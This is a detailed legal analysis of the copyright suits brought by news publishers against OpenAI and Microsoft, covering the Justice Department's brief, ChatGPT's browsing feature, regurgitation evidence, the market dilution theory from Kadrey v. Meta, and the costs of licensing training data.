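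The publishers argue that because fair use is a defense, the companies must prove that they did not harm the market. OpenAI points out that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and that OpenAI's own economist, Avi Goldfarb, found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites when people took up ChatGPT. The publishers cite Microsoft's records showing that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the publishers' sites less often than users of ordinary Bing search, although the figures are redacted. Both findings could be right, since they concern different products.

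In its own opposition, also filed on October 23, OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, the separate technology that it says lets ChatGPT discuss current news. More than 95 percent of the Times articles at issue predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. It is hard to believe that anyone would cancel a subscription because ChatGPT had learned from a 1975 article, which seriously weakens the claim that training serves the demand for news. The publishers can reply that browsing is useful only because the trained model can turn a fetched page into a fluent answer.

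### Fetching articles when users ask

OpenAI calls its RAG feature Browse. If a user asks about a hospital chain's latest earnings, ChatGPT turns the question into a query and sends it to Bing, which returns links with short snippets. ChatGPT picks the pages that look relevant, requests their text, takes an excerpt and writes an answer with links to its sources.

The publishers treat this as a further infringement because it requires new copies, often of current articles, and because the answer may satisfy someone who would otherwise have visited the site. Judge Stein would have to decide this claim even if he fully agreed with the Justice Department about training.

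OpenAI defends Browse as a research tool that extracts facts. It says the excerpts never reach the user and the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. It adds that more than 96 percent of the alleged Browse copies were only Bing's snippets, and that in those cases it never requested the article from the publisher's site. It also quotes a 2025 opinion in which Judge Stein wrote that works are not substantially similar when they share only facts and ideas.

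That opinion helps OpenAI defend the answer, but OpenAI must also justify the copy it used to write the answer. It defends that copy with cases in which courts let people copy protected material to get at the unprotected information inside it. Those cases fit a question about a museum's opening hours very well but a summary of a long investigation less well, because the summary may keep some of the reporter's selection and arrangement of the facts.

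At an earlier hearing, Digiday reports, the Times's lawyers also said that ChatGPT used recommendations from Wirecutter, the paper's product recommendation site, without proper attribution. They said this cost Wirecutter the commissions it earns when readers click through and buy. Some of the recommendations were for Black Friday and would soon lose their value. Copyright does not protect the mere choice of one vacuum cleaner over another, which may be why the lawyers invoked the "hot news" doctrine, a rule against competitors' use of time-sensitive news.

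### The implied license

If Browse is not fair use, OpenAI's second defense is that the publishers gave it an implied license, which is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. OpenAI announced its browsing bot in March 2023 and explained how to block it with two lines in a robots.txt file. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the bot. OpenAI argues that it could take the lack of a block as consent, as courts have let search engines do.

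The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and say they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. On OpenAI's own timeline, the Times had not yet blocked the browsing bot when it sued in December 2023, but it is hard to infer consent from a company that is suing over the copying. OpenAI has a better argument for consent in the nine months before the suit.

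In 2013 another judge in the same court rejected a similar defense from Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that copied Associated Press stories. OpenAI says that judge wrongly assumed robots.txt could only admit or exclude all bots, when publishers can block each of OpenAI's bots separately. But blocking OpenAI's bot in robots.txt would not have stopped Bing from supplying snippets, which make up nearly all the alleged copies. Judge Stein also dismissed an earlier claim against OpenAI because a robots.txt file is only a request, yet OpenAI now wants the absence of such a file to count as permission.

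### The response to the Justice Department

Times spokesperson Graham James responded to the government's brief the next day, telling the Associated Press that the administration was "siding with a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators "whose work they stole." He said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly. James was responding to the policy more than to the legal argument, since the court still has to decide whether the companies "stole" anything.

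Kint accused the Department of putting "its thumb on the scale" and called the national security argument industry lobbying in disguise. He welcomed a demand from Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer allied with Trump's movement, that the Department withdraw the filing. Kint also repeated the publishers' brief's argument that every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would prefer to take it free and let the others pay for it. If they all take it free, the journalism may not survive. This possibility is as relevant to the government's concerns as to the court's, but the Department did not consider it when it described licensing fees as subsidies for old media companies.

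The main trade groups had opposed a general rule for AI training before September. In April, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance, the Authors Guild and STM, which represents scientific publishers, backed music publishers that are suing Anthropic. Their leaders warned that "categorical fair use arguments" could keep licensing partnerships from developing fully (Publishers Weekly, 2026). According to the Association of American Publishers, its head, Maria Pallante, had said in connection with the Ross case that copyright law contains no "sweeping exception" for AI companies. In its September motion, the Authors Guild accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trading pirated books with each other "as currency".

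Book publishers have their own reason to worry about the filing. The Justice Department rejected the market dilution theory, which publishers rely on in new suits against Google and Meta (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

### Whether a court can judge training by itself

Both sides accept that each use of a work needs its own justification. Kint writes that the companies must justify every stage separately, which is almost the same as the government's rule. The two sides disagree about what a judge may consider when deciding the purpose of a particular use.

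The government can cite the Supreme Court's narrow ruling in *Warhol*. The justices considered only the Warhol Foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. Judge Stein could similarly rule on training and leave ChatGPT's answers for later.

The publishers can point out that the justices, in analyzing the licensing, asked what the magazine would use Warhol's picture for. It was to illustrate a story about Prince, as Goldsmith's photograph could have done. Asking the same question about training requires a judge to consider the product, as the Copyright Office had argued. To decide why OpenAI copied the hospital investigation, for example, a judge has to consider what the finished model does.

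*Authors Guild v. Google* can also support either side. The Department of Justice relies on the Second Circuit's separate analysis of each of Google's uses. But the judges approved the scanning because of the search tool it made possible. If that tool had let people read whole books, the judges very likely would not have approved the scanning without mentioning that access.

OpenAI also relies on facts about its models' output to defend their training. It tells Judge Stein that it designed the models not to display protected text, that regurgitation is extremely rare, and that a billion people use the models for all kinds of tasks. It counts the first point in its favor under the third and fourth fair use factors. OpenAI does say that any claim about a particular answer would need separate analysis, but it separates training from output less strictly than the government does. Sag takes a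 similar view. The government is therefore defending a stricter rule than OpenAI seems to need.

The publishers have the stronger argument. A judge can rule on training before ruling on claims about output, but the Second Circuit's reasoning makes it hard to do so without considering what the copying was meant to produce and what protections the developer built. Whether considering those things helps the publishers depends on the evidence.

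### The evidence on regurgitation

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint gives examples of ChatGPT output copying its articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked to question a consultant who worked on the exhibit and to see the prompts and outputs behind it. The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles* describes an earlier motion in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts".

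The prompts matter because a model that continues an article from its opening paragraphs is doing something different from a model that recites the article when a user asks about its subject. In both cases, the model's training is the obvious source of any long passages in the output that were not in the prompt. But these examples were selected, so they can show that regurgitation happens but not how often.

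Both sides then hired experts to measure it. The results below, including those of the publishers' experts, come from OpenAI's motion, so OpenAI chose what to report.

| Who ran the test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | 24 verbatim passages, or 0.00012 percent |
| Publishers' experts | Ran several analyses of actual chats | Rates from 0.000002 percent (The Intercept) to 0.00011 percent (the Times and Daily News papers) |
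| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected more than 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Aimed more than 9,400 adversarial prompts at 19 articles, one from each outlet | On average, 2.3 percent of an article's text |
| Experts for the Times, Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Used more than 250 million prompts, including on nonpublic models and with settings unavailable in ordinary ChatGPT | Partial regurgitation of under 2.6 percent of articles, averaging under 4.4 percent of each |

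The searches of ordinary chats are good evidence of what users receive. The two longest passages ran to 29 and 43 words, which nobody would read in place of an article. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 verbatim passages. In the authors' cases, OpenAI reports a similarly tiny rate for books, at most 0.00007 percent of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). On the question of whether the publishers have lost many readers to regurgitation, these numbers are strong evidence for OpenAI.

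Users' conversations with ChatGPT show very little about how much of the articles a model has stored, because most people use it to fix code or write emails, and very few ask it to reproduce a newspaper article from 1975. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse such requests. The count of 24 covers only verbatim copying, so it would exclude an answer that closely followed an article but changed some words.

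The tests that tried to force out text are more informative about storage, but they too can only establish a minimum, since a model may contain passages that nobody managed to extract. Because the archives are huge, even a small percentage can represent many articles. If 2.6 percent of the Times's 6.03 million asserted articles were partly recoverable, that would be about 157,000 articles. But 4.4 percent of the 2,000-word hospital investigation is only 88 words. OpenAI compares this with the 16 percent of a book that the plaintiffs' researchers extracted in *Authors Guild*, where Google still won. OpenAI's own adversarial test used too few articles to show much. An average of 2.3 percent across 19 articles could mean a sentence or two from each, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the others.

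The publishers also say OpenAI has affected what evidence can now be found. In a memo that MediaPost quotes, they complain that "significant tranches of historical evidence" are unavailable and that, after they sued, OpenAI added blocks and filters aimed specifically at their works. In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they filed the motion after questioning an OpenAI employee under oath, though most of that testimony is not public. If their accusation is right, OpenAI could have told them long ago which articles it had copied. That information would matter more for the acquisition and training claims than for the regurgitation rate.

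The court has partly dealt with the complaint about filters. In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations in their opening reports. The experts probably searched both the 88 million older logs and the 20 million in the sample, since these add up to 108 million. If so, they found about one alleged regurgitation in every 1.6 million chats, a lower rate than in the sample alone. The experts used different methods, but the older logs do not seem to contain the widespread copying the publishers may have hoped to find.

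So even if the publishers persuade Judge Stein to consider output, the evidence on verbatim copying may favor OpenAI. Their evidence is stronger on answers that restate an article's information in new words. But under the Second Circuit's rule, losing a sale to someone who only wanted a fact generally does not count as market harm.

### Who filed amicus briefs

A wide range of groups filed the 56 amicus briefs, just over half of which supported the plaintiffs. Hendrix lists many of the filers.

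| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| For the publishers and authors | News/Media Alliance, Association of American Publishers, Copyright Alliance, Digital Content Next, ProPublica, PEN America, the record industry's trade group, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, both Writers Guilds, filmmaker Ken Burns, economist Joseph Stiglitz |
| For OpenAI and Microsoft | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, American Library Association, Authors Alliance, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the AI companies Midjourney and Runway, Khosla Ventures, writer Kevin Kelly |
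| For neither | Wikimedia Foundation, Institute for Intellectual Property and Social Justice, law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, venture capitalist Michael Moritz |

Members of Congress filed too. Most of the entertainment industry backed the plaintiffs, but writers and journalists were divided. Authors Alliance supports OpenAI, while the Authors Guild is suing it, and the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind joined a brief that OpenAI cites in its favor. Librarians mostly supported the defendants, as did the American Council of the Blind.

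Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, and the Human Consent Foundation told the court they advocated no outcome, but they argued that licenses for AI training are workable, which helps the plaintiffs. Actor Cate Blanchett and director Steven Soderbergh joined them.

OpenAI included Sag's brief among the filings it excerpted in October, although he is neutral. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out the brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which agrees with OpenAI about training but not about Browse.

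## Whether competition from AI-written text counts as market harm

Even if ChatGPT almost never reproduces a newspaper article, people may read its answers instead of the newspaper. Publishers and authors would then lose money to text that copies none of their protected expression. Whether that loss counts against fair use is probably the sharpest legal disagreement between the Justice Department and the Copyright Office.

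### Three kinds of harm

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of a use on the market for the copied work or on its value, but some losses do not count. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court held that when a parody ruins a song's sales by making people laugh at it, the harm is irrelevant because the parody does not replace the song. The Court also told judges to consider what would happen if many people did what the defendant did.

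Suppose a Times critic visits a new restaurant in Queens four times and writes a 900-word review. OpenAI then trains a model on the review without permission. The newspaper could lose money in three ways.

- Someone asks ChatGPT for the review, and it prints most of the critic's paragraphs. This is a copied review.
- Someone asks where to eat in Queens, and ChatGPT describes the restaurant in new words, using the menu and other public facts. The reader never opens the Times. This is a competing review, and market dilution is the effect of a great many of them.
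- OpenAI would have paid to train on the review if it had needed permission, and the Times never gets the money. This is a lost license fee.

The Department and the U.S. Copyright Office agree that a copied review could replace the original. The Department leaves the license fee out of its argument on market harm, but the Office would sometimes count it. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Chhabria refused to count license fees for any transformative use, to avoid the circularity that had also troubled the Office.

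He cited, among other cases, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision about concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead. Judge Stein is bound by both that decision and *Texaco*, in which the same court counted lost fees for photocopying. The court found the book's use of the posters transformative but Texaco's photocopying mostly not. So the Times's claim to a lost fee probably depends on whether Judge Stein finds training transformative.

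### The case for counting dilution

The Copyright Office relied on the wording of section 107, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect. For example, the Office said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that developers used for training, and will have more trouble finding them.

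In music, streaming services divide a pool of royalties among songs, so more songs can mean less money for each. The Office cited the indictment of a North Carolina musician who had collected more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows how large numbers of AI songs can take money from other musicians, but the streaming was fraudulent, so it is not evidence that listeners preferred those songs.

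Chhabria worked out the theory in more detail less than seven weeks later. He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution", and that a romance novel written by an LLM has replaced one written by a person if someone buys it instead.

Meta objected that this kind of harm had never made a difference in a fair use case. Chhabria answered by starting from the Supreme Court's test of whether widespread conduct like the defendant's would have a "substantially adverse impact" on the market for the original. When a person copies one work to make another that is only loosely similar, the lost sales are usually too few to meet that test, but an LLM can produce millions of works in a tiny fraction of the time. On this view, judges do not need a new rule for AI, because this kind of loss was always relevant but used to be too small to matter.

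A program that can review every restaurant in New York in an afternoon, and do it again the next week, could take far more readers from the Times than a rival critic who learned the trade by reading the paper.

Chhabria also tied the harm to the copying. He thought LLMs would write worse if developers had not trained them on copyrighted books, so copying the books makes the competition stronger. He distinguished earlier cases in which courts let companies copy software to build compatible games or a rival console. Those products, he said, did not benefit from the creative expression in the copied software, whereas LLMs do benefit from the expression in the books.

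He expected lesser-known writers to suffer more than famous ones. AI-written books might draw readers away from lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, though not from Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*. They would not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news was especially exposed because its readers mostly want clear, accurate information and may not much care whether a person wrote it.

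### The Justice Department's objections

The Department of Justice argues that training and output are separate uses, so any harm that later output might do is "simply not relevant". It accuses Chhabria of conflating the two.

But a copy that stays inside a company can affect a market only through what the company does with it. If harm from later products never counts, a company could train a model on the Times's reviews to build a rival restaurant guide, and a judge would still have to find that the training did no harm.

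The Department also argues that, even if a judge does consider output, copyright does not protect a genre, because a genre is an idea. It quotes the Seventh Circuit's remark that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet or a limerick. By the same reasoning, the Times cannot own restaurant reviewing. The Department concludes that output can cause relevant harm only if it is substantially similar to the original.

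That conclusion confuses whether OpenAI copied the review with whether the copying should be excused. Substantial similarity is a test for infringement, and the copy at issue is the one OpenAI made for training, which is identical to the original. Courts therefore don't need to compare ChatGPT's answer with the review to establish copying. Congress told judges to consider the market effect of copying when they decide whether to excuse it.

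*Authors Guild v. Google* gives the Department better support and, unlike *Kadrey*, binds Judge Stein. The Second Circuit tied market harm to "widespread revelation of sufficiently significant portions of the original", and a competing review reveals none of the original. The court also held that sales lost to readers who only wanted a fact do not count, which is a problem for newspapers. Chhabria thought news was vulnerable because readers want the facts, but the Times does not own the facts in its articles. Judge Stein could still distinguish the case, since Google's tool helped people find books and did not write any.

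The Department also dismisses the dilution passage in *Kadrey* as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case. That is right, because Chhabria ruled for Meta and would have done so even if he had rejected the theory. But the Department's claim that he adopted it "without the benefit of briefing" is only partly true. The plaintiffs had left dilution out of their complaint and their own motion, but Meta argued against the theory, as did a group of law professors in an amicus brief. The briefing Chhabria received on dilution therefore mostly favored the Department's view. He cited Meta and the professors, along with an article by Sag, before rejecting their position.

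Finally, the Department says the public benefits of LLMs "far outweigh" any competitive harm. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court weighed the benefits of copying against the money the owner was likely to lose. Besides the help LLMs give with stories and songs, the Department notes that Times writers use them to "conceptualize and edit" articles, and that an independent writer used one in criticizing the newspaper's coverage of data centers and water.

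Chhabria also considered public benefits and thought they slightly favored Meta. He gave most weight to benefits connected with creating new expression, and little to uses such as Llama's help with taxes. He expected developers who lost to buy licenses rather than abandon LLMs. If he is right, the benefit to weigh is the difference in value between models trained with and without licenses, which is much smaller than the value of having LLMs at all.

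### The Joan Didion example

The Department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion should have owed Ernest Hemingway money every time she published something, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. It takes the story from an interview in *The Paris Review*. Judge Alsup had made a similar comparison in *Bartz*, where he thought the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

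The Didion example is better than Trump's comparison with a person who reads a book, because Didion did make copies. But the Department misstates what follows from Chhabria's logic. He treats the copying as the possible infringement, so Didion could have faced a claim for typing out the stories but not for her own books. She would almost certainly have won, since her typing did no substantial harm to Hemingway's market. She published five novels in her life. In his answer to Alsup, Chhabria wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works.

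The scientists in *Texaco* may be a closer human comparison. They also copied in order to learn, and their employer still lost. Training an LLM is more transformative than photocopying, so *Texaco* does not settle the matter against OpenAI, but it does show that learning alone does not excuse copying.

The Department's example still raises a fair question about how far a rule based on scale would reach. Authors Alliance opposes the dilution theory in its amicus brief, and Kang quotes its warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A publisher might use the theory against a prolific human author who had copied something. Chhabria's requirement of substantial harm should defeat most such claims, but the author would still have to pay a lawyer to fight them.

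### Lee's constitutional objection

The Department relied on Edward Lee's article *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* for its point about genres. Lee had raised the objection in June 2025, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Why copyright dilution, endorsed by the Copyright Office's Report* (2025), and he summarizes the finished article in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New Paper* (2026). He goes further than the Department, arguing that courts would violate the Constitution by adopting the dilution theory.

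Lee bases part of his argument on the Constitution, which lets Congress give authors exclusive rights only in "their respective Writings". A romance novelist wrote her own novels, not the genre, so Lee concludes that copyright cannot protect her from other people's novels if they copy nothing of hers.

Lee also relies on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treats fair use and the rule against owning ideas as copyright's built-in protections for speech. Lee argues that the dilution theory would alter both, so it would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. He thinks speculation about lost sales is not a compelling interest, and that the theory discriminates against people who believe in AI and use it to create.

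*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives the best scholarly reply. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romance novels, they compete with her but do not infringe. An AI developer, however, has copied Cartland's books, and her claim is about those copies. The competing AI-generated novels matter only as evidence of how the copying affected her market.

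This answers much of Lee's argument about congressional power. Cartland would get no right over the genre, and a company that trained only on licensed or very old books could still flood it with AI-written ones. Lee could respond that the distinction means little if developers cannot build a useful model without the copies, because a charge for copying would then also be a charge on lawful speech.

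His claim to strict scrutiny is uncertain too. Yen (2020), in *Rethinking Copyright's Relationship to the First Amendment*, writes that the Supreme Court has in effect required only rational-basis review of copyright law, the most lenient test, though Yen would apply strict scrutiny to a few parts of it. Tushnet (2026), in *History and Tradition in First Amendment Intellectual Property Cases*, observes that the Court has used broad historical analogies to allow new restrictions on speech in this field. Dilution has little historical precedent, so Lee might do better than earlier challengers. The discrimination charge seems weaker, since the theory depends on copying and scale and would apply equally to someone who dislikes AI but uses it anyway.

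The Department did not adopt the constitutional argument. It said only that any new law on the issue would be subject to "any applicable constitutional constraints".

### Evidence of displacement

Chhabria complained that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not shown whether Llama could write books like theirs, whether those books would compete in the same markets, how many sales the plaintiffs would lose, or how much of that loss would come from Meta's freedom to copy their books.

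For an experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages per author. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books.

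The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgments in all. The table shows the share that favored the AI passage. The percentages for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios, and those for fine-tuning are the researchers' own estimates.

| Readers and question | AI with prompting only | AI after fine-tuning |
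|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | About 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: which is better written? | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | About 51% | 80% |
| General readers: which is better written? | About 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The trained writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only the raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a publishable book.

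The experiment is good evidence that an AI model can write short passages that readers like, and that copying an author's books makes the model's imitations of that author much better. These results concern competing text rather than copied text, because the researchers checked that the fine-tuned models had not reproduced the authors' passages. The experiment did not measure license fees.

The experiment is weaker evidence of lost sales. The human passages were also imitations, so readers chose between a machine's version of Atwood and a younger writer's, not Atwood's own writing. The researchers nevertheless infer that authors with distinctive voices face considerable competition. Nobody in the experiment spent money or knew which passages were AI-written, and the general readers agreed very little with one another. However, the models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

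The experiment also only partly matches OpenAI's conduct, because the plaintiffs in New York object mainly to general training, not to fine-tuning on one author. Chakrabarty and colleagues think general models have a stronger claim to fair use than fine-tuned ones. They suggest allowing general training if developers stop their models from imitating individual authors, except in parody. General readers in the experiment preferred the AI's writing even without fine-tuning, but no model in it was trained without copyrighted books, so it cannot show how much those books contributed to that preference.

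They also cite a blind quiz in the Times in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. The quiz also concerns competing text, and people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a representative sample of book buyers.

In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in its training data. Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, so this is mainly evidence about the effect of competing text, rather than copies, on sales. But the finding covers only a short period after one model's release, and dilution would presumably build up over years and come from many models. The plaintiffs' expert cited reports of AI-written books "flooding Amazon", which are evidence that many such books were offered for sale but do not show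 that anyone bought them instead of the plaintiffs' books.

For news, the closest evidence is the traffic data from OpenAI's economist and from Microsoft's records, which support different conclusions. Traffic figures cannot distinguish readers who skip the Times because the chatbot copied an article from those who skip it because the chatbot gave the facts in new words. They also cannot separate the effects of training from those of fetching current articles, which both products do. Like the sales figures, they do not measure lost license fees.

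### The theory in court since *Kadrey*

Alsup had rejected the theory two days before Chhabria endorsed it, writing that such competition is not the kind of displacement "that concerns the Copyright Act". *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* note the split, and Fenwick describes Chhabria's opinion as a roadmap for other authors. In March 2026, Lee still described Chhabria's court as the only federal court to have embraced dilution.

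The Third Circuit's September decision against Ross Intelligence may indirectly help the theory. Ross lost even though its answers copied none of the protected text, and the trial judge had found that it did not make the Westlaw headnotes available to the public. That gives the publishers an argument against the Department's view that only substantially similar output can do relevant harm. Sag and other professors had told the Third Circuit that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such.

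Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants. But Ross was competing with one particular product, which is much closer to ordinary substitution than a flood of AI-written romance novels is.

The dilution argument is now before Judge Stein, and the outcome may depend on what each side has to prove. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit held that publishers did not need sales data to show market harm when a website was giving away complete copies of their books, because the harm was self-evident. Chhabria would not infer harm in the same way for Llama, because it did not give away books. Once Meta had offered evidence that it had done no harm, he expected the plaintiffs to respond with their own evidence.

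If Judge Stein takes that approach, the plaintiffs will lack the study of AI-written books that he struck in October. If he accepts the theory and the remaining evidence conflicts, a jury may have to resolve the factual dispute. Chhabria said he would have sent the fourth factor to a jury in *Kadrey* if the authors had offered any evidence a jury could use.

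## Whether paying for training data would weaken American AI

Before discussing the fair use factors, the Department of Justice predicts that if the court ruled against OpenAI on training, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the license fees. Established media would collect a disproportionate share of those fees, and small publishers would find it harder to compete. The department also predicts that foreign rivals would gain an advantage and national security would suffer.

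The Department does not estimate what licenses would cost, although most of these predictions depend on the price. The price also matters legally, because a judge may weigh public benefits under the fourth fair use factor. If licenses were cheap and easy to get, the public would gain little from letting developers train without them.

### Footnote 13

The Department comes closest to discussing the price of licensing in footnote 13, where it "takes no position" on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. It says that requiring paid licenses would "at least hamper innovation", whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. It adds that the requirement would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

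Two weeks later, Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the plaintiffs, criticized the footnote in an article for *Fortune*. Shah (2026), in *Ziff Davis CEO*, cites the dozens of licensing deals that publishers have already announced with AI developers as evidence that licensing is not a logistical problem, and argues that the dispute is "simply about costs".

The Department's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a requirement can slow an industry whether it is expensive or impossible to meet. But how much it slows the industry depends on the question the Department declined to answer, so a judge reading the footnote cannot tell whether the cost would be small or ruinous.

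Shah also overstates what the Department conceded. He quotes its remark that publishers large and small "could enter (and have entered)" into licensing agreements, but leaves out the end of the sentence, which limits the remark to "specialized access" to material such as real-time and paywalled content. The Department did not concede that there is a working market for training licenses.

### What developers have paid

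Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* notes that the best-known deals are confidential agreements between publishers and major AI companies. Outsiders therefore know few of the prices. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, counts about 50 publicly reported deals for LLMs. Sag, in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, says the leading developers' deals are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's partners include Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, Hearst and News Corp. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

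Those sums pay for more than training. Sag writes that Axel Springer and News Corp are selling access to paywalled articles and the right to deliver summaries of them in ChatGPT. Reddit has sold its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI even though it does not own the copyright in them and so could not sue either company for infringement. Developers might keep paying for this kind of access even if they won on fair use.

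The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* gives a clearer figure per work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each, which shows that a leading developer can absorb a bill of that size. But the figure is a poor guide to what a willing buyer would pay to license a book. Anthropic had already won on the training claim and was settling to avoid the risk of statutory damages for its pirated copies, and it got no license for future training.

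Shah notes that royalties and licensing payments in the American music industry total less than $20 billion a year. He says a similar amount for news publishers would be a "rounding error" in LLM companies' expenses, since OpenAI alone has told investors it expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030.

If OpenAI spreads the $750 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $150 billion a year on computing. If OpenAI and four other large developers split a $20 billion annual bill for training data equally, OpenAI would pay $4 billion a year, or about 2.7 percent of its computing spending. If it paid the whole bill itself, the figure would be about 13 percent.

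A cost equal to 2.7 percent of planned spending is not negligible, but it probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from building models. The actual share could be lower or higher. The $20 billion is Shah's illustration, and actual deals with news publishers have been far smaller. But novelists, photographers and everyone else whose work developers use would also want to be paid. The $750 billion is a spending plan, which depends on OpenAI continuing to earn or raise the money.

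### Whether licensing can cover billions of works

Sag thinks that even if developers could afford deals with publishers, they would still lack most of the training data they need. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sag and a colleague calculated that the Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much, and even then the text would lack the variety a general model needs. He writes that Times articles might be a useful addition to the training data, but that a few such sources wouldn't be enough.

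A developer can negotiate with Condé Nast, which controls many magazines that are clearly worth something as a collection, but not with everyone who has written a blog post or product review. Most of these people do not manage their copyrights, and each post or review adds almost nothing to the model, so finding its owner would cost more than the text is worth.

Shah responds that the music industry solved this problem decades ago with ASCAP and BMI, organizations that license songs on behalf of many songwriters and publishers. He adds that Cloudflare, Tollbit and other services now offer websites a simple way to collect payment from AI companies. But ASCAP bases its payments on data about which songs people play. Sag argues that nobody can reliably trace how much a given article contributed to a model's answer, so the best a collecting body for LLMs could do is divide its money equally among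 everyone with a claim.

If such a body divided $20 billion among ten billion works, each would earn $2. ASCAP does not send direct deposits of less than $1 or checks of less than $100, because smaller payments would not justify the expense of sending them. A person with one old blog post would probably receive nothing after costs, while a publisher with a million articles would receive $2 million before costs. Sag compares the result to a tax.

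Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, limits his argument to professional work and calls the problem of licensing the whole internet a "red herring". The association has about 110 members, and a license with one publisher might cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that several developers reportedly used, contained around 190,000 books. For news, he cites research in which Ziff Davis found that 15 publishing groups accounted for 10 to 13 percent of the web addresses in three datasets related to OpenAI's early training data.

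Those figures support both men's arguments. Fifteen negotiations are manageable, but they would leave about 87 to 90 percent of the addresses uncovered. Stratton doesn't say how developers should license the rest.

His distinction also has no obvious basis in copyright ownership, since the law protects both a blogger's post and a Times article. A ruling by Judge Stein that all training on copyrighted text needs permission would apply to both. A judge could distinguish between them under the fourth fair use factor by counting lost licensing fees only where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, as the Copyright Office suggested. Developers would then have to pay professional publishers but could still claim fair use for most of the web. This approach seems more workable than requiring licenses for everything, but the Department does not discuss it.

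The Department mentions collective licensing in its summary of the Framework, but it does not consider whether collective licenses would reduce the burdens it predicts a page later. The antitrust exemption that the White House suggested would save both sides time by allowing joint negotiations. It would not help with owners who never join a group, so it addresses Stratton's problem better than Sag's.

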